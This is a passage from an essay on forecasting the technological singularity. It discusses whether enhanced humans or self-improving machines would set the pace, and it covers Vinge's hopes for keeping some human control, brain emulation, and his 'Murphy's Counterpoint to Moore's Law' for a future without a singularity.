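If people were enhanced while machines also improved themselves, the faster process would determine the pace of change. Present evidence suggests that the machines would be faster. A child born in mid-2027 would be one at Kokotajlo's median date for expert-level AI and five at the Metaculus date for AGI. Even if governments delayed superintelligence until 2040, the child would be only twelve or thirteen.

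Vinge hoped in 2005 that researchers with better tools and interfaces could keep up as the runaway approached. He thought this might let some people think about what was happening and keep some control over it, though he did not expect it to slow the transition. For that to work, their understanding would have to improve about as fast as the machines did. Brain emulation is the main exception to this speed gap between people and machines, because copied people could think and improve as fast as their hardware allowed. Forecasters would then have to predict the behavior of people who had familiar human motives but thought and improved much faster than humans do now.

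Whether enhanced people or superintelligent machines came first would matter most for the aims that superintelligence pursued. If enhanced people came first and stayed in charge, their values would shape the machines, as far as alignment methods allowed. If the machines came first, they might design the enhancements, and people would become smarter in whatever ways the machines or their owners preferred.

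### Neither

Extending a trend works as long as whatever produced it continues. If neither machines nor people became much smarter, people of ordinary intelligence would go on making discoveries, and past data would remain a reasonable guide to population, energy use and the price of computing. Forecasters would still miss wars and surprising inventions.

They would still have to understand what caused a trend. In the 1998 exchange, Alexander Chislenko recalled calculating with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

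Vinge's own explanation for a future without a singularity was a half-serious rule he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". It holds that software's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Hardware could therefore improve exponentially while software improved by the same modest amount each time. For example, if a thousandfold improvement in hardware raised a program's effectiveness from 10 to 20, the next thousandfold improvement would raise it only to 30.

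Vinge listed some symptoms of a future without a singularity, including failures of large software projects and falling demand for faster hardware. AI companies still want all the computing power they can get, so the second symptom is missing for now. But Vinge also imagined analysts in 2050 explaining why no singularity had happened, and he was sure most would say the outcome had been obvious all along.
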